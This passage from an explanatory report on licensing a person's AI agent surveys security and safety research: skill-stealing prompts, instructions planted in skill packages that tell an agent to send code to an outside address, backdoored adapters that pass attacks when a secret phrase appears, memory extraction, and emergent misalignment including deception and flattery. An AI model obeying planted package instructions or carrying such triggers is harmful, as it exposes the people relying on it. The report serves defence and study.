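that is, as training from scratch without her records. Retraining achieves this but costs as much as the original training. A company that plans ahead can reduce the cost by dividing the data into, say, 20 groups and training a separate model on each. It then has to retrain only the group that contained Mira, though 20 models trained on little data each may do worse than one trained on everything.

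### How well unlearning works

Most companies would use a cheaper approximation. They would train the finished model to make Mira's texts less likely while keeping its other answers the same. The model may stop repeating her rules, but that doesn't prove the rules are gone.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger tested this by retraining "unlearned" models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten, then asking about other forgotten facts that couldn't be inferred from the first set. After a little retraining, the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

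Unlearned knowledge can also come back by accident. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compressed unlearned models by storing each weight with only four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. In models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve general ability, compression raised the share of the targeted knowledge they retained from about 21% to 83%. The unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding undid much of it.

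Later work is more encouraging. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues damaged an unlearned model's weights with random noise, then trained the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. The retrained model learned the behaviour without most of the hidden knowledge. At the strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model that had never seen the data, and the method used 60 to 80% of the computation needed for full retraining. The main tests used small models on artificial language and arithmetic tasks, so it is less clear how well the method would remove one engineer's habits from a very large model.

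Current methods may do even better. But a promise to unlearn is worth little unless the company also retrains and compresses the model and shows that the knowledge does not return. It is safer for Mira to forbid training on shared weights from the start.

Regulators can require a company to delete a whole model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the photo app company Everalbum of deceiving its users and required it to delete face recognition models it had built with their photographs. Deletion avoids any argument about whether unlearning worked, but it is so expensive for the company that regulators will probably reserve it for serious misconduct.

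### Copying an agent through its answers

With hosted access, cancelling the key cuts the bank off from Mira's agent but doesn't stop it from using a substitute built from the agent's output. During the licence, the bank collects thousands of pairs, each made up of a piece of code and the agent's comments on it. It can use these pairs to train its own model to produce the same comments, a method called *distillation*.

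This can be cheap. In 2023, a Stanford team spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and used them to train Alpaca, a small model that followed instructions similarly. The bank may not need to train a model at all. It could give a few hundred of the comments to a strong model and ask it to write down the rules behind them. The result would be a skill package much like Mira's, including many of its mistakes. Unlike the attacks on agents' private files, this requires only the ordinary answers the bank has paid for.

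The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Delphina, an AI company unrelated to Delphi, bans customers from reselling access or using outputs to train a competing product. Mira could put both clauses in her contract, but she could act on a breach only after discovering it. Usage limits slow down a customer who is collecting outputs as training examples. Her server could also flag unusual patterns, such as a long series of tiny programs that each contain one fault, but a bank reviewing its normal code would collect plenty of examples without producing such a pattern.

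A watermark may provide evidence. In the best-known design, from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves before each word fragment, and the program nudges the model towards green. A reader sees nothing strange. Someone with the key counts the green fragments *g* in a text of *T* fragments and calculates

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

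An unmarked text should be about half green. If 130 of 200 fragments are green, *z* is 30/7.07, or about 4.2, and roughly one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high. An equally green review comment of 25 fragments has a *z* of only 1.5, which about one unmarked comment in fifteen would reach, so Mira would need to test many comments together. She would also have to run the base model herself, since most closed models don't let customers change how they choose words.

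A watermark can pass from the answers to a model trained on them. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) could detect such training with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. But Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed the inherited watermark by rewriting the training text or by correcting for the watermark when the new model ran. A watermark would therefore help catch careless copiers more often than determined ones. It also wouldn't reveal copying if the bank extracted the rules and reworded them.

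Mira could plant marks in the content instead, as mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to catch plagiarists. Her agent might always list five harmless formatting points in an odd order. If the bank's next reviewer used the same order, she would have reason to ask whether it was copied from her agent. She could also give each recipient a different order, which would help her trace a leaked file.

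To keep provenance records, her server can sign each answer with a cryptographic key and log the time, the customer and the version of the agent. The signature proves that her agent gave a particular answer, which helps if the consultancy is accused of inventing advice. It can't show what somebody later did with the answer, but she could use the log to compare the bank's new model with the comments the bank received.

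### Agents that negotiate licences

Lawyers and negotiations can cost more than a small licence is worth. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) proposes that creators' agents negotiate access, credit and payment directly with the agents of people who want to use the creators' work. The paper counts roughly 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026. Its examples involve large businesses such as News Corp, whose agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million.

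The economic argument is sound but incomplete. If a small firm would pay $60 to run Mira's rules on one project, and Mira would accept $40, both would gain from a deal, but they won't make one if it takes an hour of a lawyer's time. An agent that could settle the terms for a dollar would make thousands of such licences possible.

Jurcys and Fenwick recognise that agents may also misunderstand each other, come into conflict or collude. If a thousand reviewers used agents built on the same model, the agents might all arrive at the same high price without conspiring, and customers would face something like a cartel. The paper therefore combines the proposal with legal rules, technical protocols and institutions that supervise the market.

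For Mira, though, bargaining is easier than enforcing the deal. An agent can agree in a second that a buyer will delete her files in two years, but it is no better able than she is to check that the buyer does. Automated deals could make checking harder by giving her a thousand recipients to watch instead of three. The proposal also concerns copyright works, while much of what the bank wants from her is method, which copyright doesn't protect, so her agent would mostly be selling access.

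There should also be limits on what her agent can license without her approval. It has access to her lowest price, which a buyer's agent may try to extract. Some decisions should stay with her in any case, and the NO FAKES Act would require her own signature on a licence for her voice. It would be sensible to let the agent sell hosted reviews at fixed prices, up to a monthly limit, and have it refer every request for files, voice or a new kind of use to her.

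### A licence for Mira

The table lists the terms of a two-year licence for the bank and shows which ones software can enforce. For terms marked "Contract only", Mira's remedy is to complain or sue.

| Term | If Mira hosts the agent | If the bank holds the files |
|---|---|---|
| The bank reviews only its own code | Partly: the server can reject other tasks but can't tell who owns the code | Contract only |
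| No more than 5,000 reviews a month | Yes | Contract only, with a right to audit |
| No resale or sharing | Partly: limits make large-scale resale obvious | Partly: hidden marks can identify a leaked copy |
| No training on the agent's answers | Partly: limits slow it and watermarks may reveal it | Contract only |
| No training of shared models on the files | Yes, because the bank never receives them | Contract only |
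| No use of Mira's name or voice | Contract only | Contract only |
| A human approves every code change | Contract only | Contract only, unless the bank's own systems require it |
| Mira can correct a dangerous rule | Yes, at once | Only when the bank installs the correction |
| Either side can leave with 60 days' notice | Yes | Contract only |
| Use ends after two years | Yes | Contract only, or partly with sealed hardware |
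| The bank deletes all copies and confirms it in writing | Nothing to delete except answers, if the contract covers them | Contract only |

The licence should also let the bank keep the comments it has already received, since the bank needs a record of why it changed its code. The licence should name who pays if a rule lets a serious fault through. Its list of permitted uses should be specific, for the same reasons that consent in general should be.

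The bank can reasonably insist on holding the files, because its code is more sensitive than Mira's checklist. If it does, she should charge an upfront fee she would accept even if the bank never deleted them. The consultancy should get only hosted access. Its clients will treat the agent's answers as hers, so she needs to be able to correct or stop the agent the same day. A 60-day notice period should not apply when the agent is giving harmful advice.

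## What a transferred agent can leak and how it can be tampered with

A licence binds only the people who sign it, so a client of the consultancy could still try to get Mira's stand-in to reveal her old messages. A stranger could insert a harmful instruction into the bank's copy of her rules, or use a stolen copy of the agent to ask her clients for money. Defences exist against all of these attacks, but most make the agent less useful or take up someone's time.

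### Getting records out of a memory store

Anything in an agent's prompt can end up in its reply, including the records it has just looked up. An attacker can therefore obtain records by getting the agent to look them up and repeat them, without breaking into the memory store.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) measured how many stored records could be extracted from two research agents, each running on GPT-4o with 200 records in memory. Thirty messages extracted 50 records from an agent that answers questions about patients' files and 26 from one that shops online. The first agent looked up four records per message and the second looked up three, so 30 messages could have exposed at most 120 records from the first and 90 from the second.

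The hospital agent leaked 20 records when it matched them by meaning, compared with 50 when it matched them by spelling. With matching by spelling, enlarging its store from 50 records to 500 raised the number leaked from 31 to 59 but cut the share leaked from 62% to 12%. The lower share offers limited protection, since a persistent attacker can send more than 30 messages.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic further protect ordinary assistants by tying each user's memory to that user, so one customer's questions can't bring up another's records. But Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Isolated but Exposed* that an outside tool can still collect those records. Agents often include remembered facts when they call a tool, for example by sending a medical condition to a booking service, and a malicious tool can reply in a way that makes the agent send more. In simulations with agents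 running on GPT-5 mini, the researchers recovered 80.0% of the stored records when users could trigger the tool without limit, and 47.0% when users triggered it only 20 times.

Isolation would protect Mira's stand-in less, because all of the consultancy's clients would query the same store of her messages. The surest defence is to keep anything that clients mustn't see out of that store. Mira could give the stand-in notes on her past projects, with names left out, and keep the messages on her own machine. The stand-in would then have less information to work from, and models in Goyal and Ray's tests answered far fewer questions correctly from notes than from full transcripts. She should also limit the stand-in to a few tools she trusts, even if it then can't book meetings in every client's calendar.

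### What an adapter remembers

An adapter contains no readable messages, but it can memorise them. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much by training adapters on random sequences. Random text has no grammar or meaning to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by remembering it. Each sequence consisted of 64 word fragments from a list of 2,048, which takes

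64 × log₂ 2,048 = 64 × 11 = 704 bits

to write down. If the trained model needs only 100 more bits to reproduce a sequence, it has stored the other 604.

On a very small base model, the adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained weight. At 2 bits per weight, the phone adapter in *Heirloom*, with its 17.4 million weights, could hold about 4.4 megabytes if it were trained only to store data. That is more than the plain text of *War and Peace*. Tan and colleagues also planted secret numbers in the training examples for an ordinary task. Standard training stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones.

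Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, reached a more reassuring result for adapters. They let trained models write 1,000 texts freely and checked them for plagiarism from the training data. When they trained all of a small model's weights on data that repeated every text 20 times, more than half of its output paraphrased that data. When they trained adapters instead, the rate stayed near zero.

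The two results are compatible because a model can store a detail and still be unlikely to mention it unprompted. Free writing is therefore a better test of what leaks by accident than of what an attacker could get by asking. Wang and Li also attached their adapters only to the model's attention layers, and Tan and colleagues found that adapters there store about a third less than in the other main layers. Many adapters, including the standard version in Dinh and colleagues' study, are attached to both kinds of layer.

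The threat is greatest from somebody who already has part of the text. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained adapters on German hospital discharge summaries. They then gave the model the words before a person's name, plus the name's first letter, and checked whether it completed the name. A small Llama model got 91 right after training, against 25 before, though both figures covered only 15 different names. A larger Llama model got fewer right after training than before, 48 against 83. The comparison with scores before training is needed because a model can guess common names without having seen the records. On this evidence, an adapter leaks much less than the messages themselves, but it is not safe to treat it as anonymous.

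The adapter file can also reveal the subject area of its training data. According to *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026), a simple classifier can identify it from the file alone. A buyer might learn that Mira's "writing style" came partly from medical correspondence.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a dishonest supplier could rig a free base model to leak the data its users later trained it on. In realistic tests, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private queries word for word. In Mira's training data, the queries would be the messages that other people sent her. The attack depends on a common default setting that trains the model to predict the queries as well as the replies. The method in *Small Is Enough* trains the model to predict only the user's own words, so it should remove most of the danger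 at no extra expense.

Other defences have greater drawbacks. The first is redaction, but *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) cites earlier work in which attackers reconstructed redacted names from the surrounding text with high accuracy. Another is *differential privacy*, which gives a mathematical guarantee by limiting how much any one example can change the model and adding noise during training. In one of Szep and colleagues' tests, it cut the leakage of names by more than 60%, but training became unstable and the results varied widely between runs.

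Segal and colleagues propose a less demanding method. As the model chooses each word fragment, the method keeps the adapted model's preferences for only about 20 of some 32,000 candidates and takes the rest from the base model. They saw no loss of usefulness. Because the method runs while the model generates text, it protects an adapter on Mira's own server, but a recipient who had the adapter file could run it without the method.

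### Passwords, client names and the rules themselves

People also leave secrets in packages by mistake. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 packages from the public marketplace SkillsMP and found that 520 of them (3.1%) could expose passwords or keys. Most of the problems came from carelessness. The most common problem was a script that prints a password while it runs, which programmers often do to find bugs. The agent reads the printed line into its prompt, and anyone who chats with the agent can then ask for the password.

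Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, found only 12 working credentials in 238,180 packages. They counted passwords and keys that were written into the files and still worked, whereas Chen and colleagues also counted ways a package could expose its user's passwords. Both figures are useful to Mira, who is unlikely to publish a live password but could write a careless script that exposes one of the bank's.

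Deleting a secret from the original doesn't remove it from the copies. Chen and colleagues found that secrets removed from 107 projects survived in more than 50 copies that other people had made. The owner of a leaked key can still cancel it and issue a new one, but a client's name can't be reissued. Names are also harder to find automatically, because they don't start with recognisable characters as many keys do. Somebody has to read the package to find them, which takes much longer for ten years of reference files than for 3,500 words of review rules.

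The rules can leak as well, even if Mira never hands over the package. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 120 requests designed to make an agent reveal its hidden skill files, and tested such requests on three commercial platforms and five models (*Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*). They could often extract the files easily. Filtering the requests and replies cut the leakage substantially, but an attacker can try again with little effort and needs to succeed only once. Attackers also have a financial motive, since one marketplace, Claw Mart, reports that creators have earned more than $100,000 from paid skills and personas.

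*Daydreaming* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs a hidden skill from ordinary tasks, even on services that refuse to disclose it. Mira should therefore assume that a determined client will eventually get something close to her rules. Hosting still lets her charge for current versions and keep client details off the server, but she shouldn't put anything in a hosted package that would do serious harm if it became public.

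### A package is also a set of orders

The bank's staff would read Mira's package as advice, but an agent loads the same text into its prompt alongside its user's instructions. The agent may also have permission to open files, run programs and send messages. If somebody adds a line telling reviewers to send a copy of the code to an outside address "for checking", the agent may treat it as another step in the procedure. In many agent programs, any scripts in the package run with all the permissions of the person who installed them.

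In 2026, several groups measured how common such tampering is in public marketplaces. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) searched for 14 patterns that could make a package unsafe, whether or not its author meant any harm. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked only for deliberate abuse. They ran suspicious packages in sealed environments stocked with fake passwords, watched what the packages did, and reviewed the worst cases by hand. These different definitions explain most of the variation in the table.

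| Study | Packages | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 from two marketplaces | At least one of 14 unsafe patterns, deliberate or not | 26.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 from one marketplace | Could expose passwords or keys | 3.1%, including 83 malicious packages (0.5%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from two marketplaces | Harmful behaviour with signs of intent | 157 packages (0.16%) |
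| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 that two scanners had already flagged | Still suspicious after a look at the surrounding project | 15 cases (0.52% of those flagged) |

A report that a quarter of skills are "vulnerable" can therefore be true even if fewer than one in 500 are malicious. The low figures may also miss some malicious skills. Liu and colleagues ran only the 4,287 packages that a first scan had picked out, so they would have missed anything that scan overlooked. Holzbauer and colleagues had to exclude from their final check ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills where attackers seem to have been most active.

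*SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that one campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry, which implies a total of about 4,000. Holzbauer and colleagues counted 18,412 skills there on 9 March, of which 800 would be about 4%. The registry was growing so fast that any percentage soon went out of date.

A few attackers account for much of the total. Liu and colleagues traced 54.1% of their malicious packages to one actor who imitated well-known brands. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 86.3% of them used the same trick, a harmless-looking task that required the user or agent to install something else first. Others went further, and two rewrote the agent's identity and purpose. This would be especially damaging in a stand-in, because clients would blame Mira for whatever it said next.

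Scanning packages is cheap but unreliable. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 packages. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, at most 1.1% of the packages flagged by the best scanner that read only the files were malicious. Checking a package against its surrounding project cost about a cent, so the main burden is the time people spend on false alarms. A firm that gets too many false alarms may also start to ignore the scanner. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) notes that skills that are acceptable separately can do harm in combination, so a scanner that judges packages one at a time can't detect every danger.

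The bank has an easier problem than a marketplace because it knows Mira and needs only one package. Its main worry should be that someone changes the package in transit or takes over its source. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven abandoned projects whose addresses a stranger could have claimed. The bank should keep its own copy, refuse scripts, which a review checklist doesn't need, and have someone read every update before installing it. These precautions delay updates, which matters most when Mira is correcting a dangerous rule.

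Narrow permissions protect the bank even if a bad instruction reaches the agent. Mira's reviewer needs to read code and write comments. If it can't change code, open other files or reach the internet, an order to send the code elsewhere will fail. This is less convenient for the bank, because the agent can point out a missing login check but an engineer has to add it.

### Adapters with hidden triggers

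Nobody can find hidden instructions by reading an adapter, and whoever trains one can teach it to behave differently when a certain phrase appears. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, did this to a security filter that sorts incoming messages into attacks and harmless ones. Lelle added 25 poisoned training examples to 546 clean ones, and the filter then let through every attack that contained the secret phrase. It still sorted about 95% of ordinary messages correctly, so a buyer who tested it only on those would have noticed nothing. Ten poisoned examples had almost no effect on this small model, but a larger model needed only about 15.

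Researchers can detect such adapters well when they know what to look for. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 20 statistics calculated from each adapter's weights. It classified every test adapter correctly in three model families. Lelle's weight test also got a perfect score of 1 on the small model, but it scored 0.65 on the larger one, where guessing would score 0.5. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that a detector tuned for one base model works on another.

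Lelle's other test runs the adapter on trial phrases and looks for odd changes in its answers. The test carried over to the larger model without adjustment. On the small model, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms, even when none of the trial phrases resembled the secret one.

Two newer defences don't require the buyer to know the phrase. *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors a small part of the adapter while it runs and rejects inputs that cause unusual spikes in activity, though the paper acknowledges that an attacker could try to train the adapter to avoid these spikes. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) aims to repair a suspect adapter, using the observation that poisoned adapters disturb a model's refusal behaviour much more than clean ones do.

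A buyer could avoid the problem by training the adapter itself, but it would need the source person's texts. Handing over Mira's texts would protect the buyer but compromise the privacy of everyone who wrote to her. Hosted access is a better option for the consultancy because her adapter never runs on the consultancy's own machines. A hidden trigger could still give its clients bad answers, but it couldn't access the consultancy's files.

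### What a copy adds to fraud

A fraudster who writes to strangers has little use for Mira's agent. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a week-long experiment modelled on romance scams, in which people chatted with either a human operator or a language model that was not imitating anyone they knew. People trusted the model more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human operators.

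A copy becomes valuable to a fraudster when the victim knows the person it imitates. Suppose a client owes Mira $4,000 and gets a message asking him to pay it into a new account. A generic model could write a polite request, but a copy of Mira's agent could also imitate her writing style, cite the invoice number and mention that he was waiting for his own customer to pay. The players in Wellyanto and colleagues' game said they recognised people by their writing style, personality and facts about their lives. A full copy can reproduce all of these, and with a cloned voice it could also make phone calls.

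There is only indirect evidence that such a copy would succeed. Wellyanto and colleagues' stand-in often passed for its source, but the game's rules barred unrelated personal questions, and a wrong guess couldn't cost the players their own money. A suspicious client could ask something that isn't in the records, such as what Mira is doing that afternoon.

The memory store is the most dangerous part to lose, because a thief could read the invoices and feed them to any capable model, even without Mira's adapter. The consultancy's stand-in is safer on her server, where she can block a misused account. She can also tell clients now that her agent will never ask for money or change her bank details, and ask them to phone her on the number they already have if a request seems odd. The call takes a few minutes and works even against a perfect imitation of her voice, unless the thief controls her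 phone.

### What an identity check can prove

Software can do some of this checking. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that it has permission for what it is trying to do. Many agents don't meet this standard because they log in as their users, and websites can't distinguish between the two. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends access tokens that name both the user and the agent. If the consultancy's stand-in booked a meeting, the record would show that Mira's agent made the booking under her authority.

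Payment companies are adding tighter limits. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed permissions tied to the contents of one transaction, and Visa has a protocol that lets merchants verify an agent. A thief could not use a permission to pay one supplier $300 to send $3,000 somewhere else. *Provable Authority* proposes a further check, at the moment of each action, that the permission is still valid and within its spending limit.

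These systems protect Mira only if her keys stay separate from her agent's files. A thief who copies the package, memory and adapter but not the keys can imitate her but will fail the check. If the keys are in the same folder, the thief will pass the check until she cancels them. Keys that expire after an hour would limit the damage, but Mira would have to keep renewing her agent's authority, and her agent might stop in the middle of a job.

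The standards are also unsettled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, asked for comments on how to identify and authorise agents. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference talk on the agency's next steps. For now, a client may be unable to check a credential even if Mira's agent presents one, and a missing credential doesn't prove fraud.

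A valid credential also does not guarantee the content of an answer. It could show that Mira authorised the consultancy's stand-in to advise clients on software security until December. If the stand-in then told a client that a login check was unnecessary, the credential would still be genuine even if Mira disagreed with the advice.

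## Behaviour that travels with the copy

The consultancy could check Mira's credential, confirm that her files were unaltered, and still get behaviour that neither side meant to trade. Her records may contain prejudices as well as rules, and training a model on them can change how it behaves on subjects they never mention. Most of the research is about training, so it matters more to the consultancy, which may want an adapter, than to the bank, which needs only text.

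### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from data that has nothing to do with it, which they called *subliminal learning*. Their experiment uses a teacher, the model that produces the data, and a student, the model that learns from it:

1. The researchers instruct a model to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
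3. They throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it picks owls more often than before.

The effect can be large, but it is easily lost. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B and wolves. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, and the student did so in up to 50.4%. That figure fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening text that had preceded every training example. The effect was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

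Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers can carry a preference. While a model reads a text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. An instruction to love cats shifts these activations in a fairly constant direction:

v = average activations with the instruction − average activations with a neutral instruction

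The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. A student that learns to pick the same numbers acquires nearly the same shift, which also gives the student a liking for cats. When the researchers removed the shift's direction from the teacher before it wrote its numbers, the effect almost vanished. Another base model represents cats by a different direction, so the preference seldom transfers to a student built on it.

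In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models and compared them with controls whose teacher had no implanted preference.

| How the student's model differs from the teacher's | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in another order | 47% | 6.0 points |
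| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model therefore makes a big difference but isn't strictly necessary. The same study found the effect when all of a small model's weights were trained, which contradicts Nief and colleagues on that point. The disagreement hardly matters for an agent like Mira's, because her adapter uses the method for which both groups found the effect.

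### Cleaning an agent's answers before a sale

Suppose Mira sells 10,000 of her stand-in's past answers to the consultancy, which wants to train its own model. She deletes client names and anything embarrassing. If her stand-in tends to play down risks, the new model might still pick up that tendency, even if no remaining sentence expresses it. The danger is greatest if the consultancy trains the same base model that her stand-in runs on.

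Rewriting the answers may help. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo report that earlier researchers destroyed the hidden signal by shuffling the teacher's numbers or paraphrasing its answers. But when they replaced the numbers with random ones that kept only the teacher's frequencies, the new numbers still transmitted 40–92% of the preference in one model family and 5–36% in another. They also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose. Mira would be selling prose, which leaves more room for hints than numbers do.

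Testing the new model for the traits Mira knows about isn't enough either. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), student models also picked up traits related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than they picked up the teacher's own.

Mira therefore can't honestly promise that cleaned answers are free of her agent's habits. The consultancy can reduce the risk by having another model reword the answers, then training a different base model on them. It could also skip training and ask for written rules. All these experiments trained the student's weights, and loading a text file doesn't change a model's weights.

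### Bad lessons that spread

A more worrying side effect is emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful answers on other subjects, such as recommending violence as a way to make money quickly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were harmful, and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

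Mira's archive is full of insecure code because she spent ten years finding faults in such code. She usually quotes it to criticise it, so her records look more like the security course. A source person who had given careless advice would be a worse case. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

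Later work has confirmed the effect in many models but found that its size varies enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. They express each change as a share of the room left for getting worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

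A rise from 10% to 28% is therefore a shift of 0.18/0.90, or 0.2. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. It is encouraging that the two newest models changed least, but Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, which may have limited the adapter's effect. Gemma 4 also shifted by 0.425 in deception, despite its low average.

The most important revision for a buyer comes from *Conditional misalignment*, in which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual test questions were misaligned, but the figure rose to 22.3% when it was told to format its answers like code. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples didn't fully remove the problem. GPT-4.1 trained on the "security course" version also misbehaved when the questions contained cues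 from the training material, so Mira's critical comments are less reassuring than they first seemed.

A real archive is this sort of mixture, with a little bad advice among years of harmless messages. A copy trained on it could pass a general safety test but misbehave only on questions that resemble the source person's work, which are the questions the recipient bought it to answer.

### Persona vectors

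In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed detecting such changes with *persona vectors*. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that an automated procedure can find the vector from only a description of the trait. The model answers questions while displaying the trait and again while avoiding it, and the vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Blank and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction for the love of cats.

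The consultancy could measure how far the base model's activations lie along the flattery vector, then attach Mira's adapter and measure again. It could treat a large increase as a warning before any client saw an answer. Developers can also subtract the vector while the model runs. A third use, preventative steering, adds the vector during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the flattery during training, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

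Preventative steering works only in part. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, 2026) tested it on three models while training them to flatter users or make things up. Without steering, the trained models scored between 89% and 100% for the trait, and at the strongest setting they still scored between 28% and 95%. The steering also changed how often the models gave in to harmful requests. Models trained to make things up became much safer, but the results for flattery were mixed, and attacks on one model succeeded more often. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the changes in safety.

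Nadaf's results suggest another drawback. Blocking a related set of directions throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero in one model, but it also erased the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. If the same happened with Mira's adapter, the consultancy would get a safe model that no longer wrote like her. According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), it is still unknown whether persona vectors carry over between models or survive further training. For now, they are more useful for deciding what to test than for certifying that a copy is sound.

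### Whether one person's harmless data weakens refusals

Model makers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can weaken this behaviour even when the new data are harmless. The closest evidence on training a model on one person comes from fictional characters. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained 95 versions of Llama 3 8B, each on one character, such as the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*. The average refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 98.5% to 74.8%, and training on villains weakened refusals the most. In a smaller test with ten characters and three sets of requests, the average rate fell from 94.3% to 81.3% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 98.1% to 91.4% for Gemma 2 9B.

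Ordinary text can have the same effect. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on everyday questions with harmless answers, and both became more likely to help with unsafe requests. When they trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, its safety declined far less. Unfamiliar writing therefore seems to weaken safety more than training itself does. This is a concern for personal adapters, because their purpose is to teach a model to write like somebody else. *DataShield* (2026) adds that the trained model can still recognise a harmful request but has become more compliant in general.

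A person's manner may also affect how safe their copy is. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a finding that training on warm answers made models 11 percentage points more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A model trained on less agreeable data still refused, and did so in a friendly tone. An adapter trained on Mira's blunt comments might therefore be safer than one trained on the messages of a colleague who hated to disappoint anyone.

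It is much less clear that current models have this weakness. Domingues and colleagues also trained 104 adapters on harmless data, and these left the models slightly better behaved on average, with a shift of −0.023. The clear exception was Ministral 3 14B, which reached 0.275 after training on secure code. Harmless training evidently needn't weaken a 2026 model. But it is unknown whether ten years of Mira's chat messages would, because the harmless data contained the kind of answers a well-behaved assistant gives, which are very different from people's private messages.

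All the findings on training described so far come from laboratory models. The teacher models in the number experiments had been told to love an animal, the misaligned models had been trained on deliberately bad examples, and the characters were mostly invented. Shi and colleagues and Guo and colleagues trained adapters on real people's messages, but they tested whether friends recognised the copy, not whether it still refused harmful requests. None of these studies shows an agent of a real person passing on a hidden trait or becoming broadly misaligned. A buyer has reason to test a copy because of these experiments, but can't estimate from them how often a test will find a problem.

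### What a recipient can read

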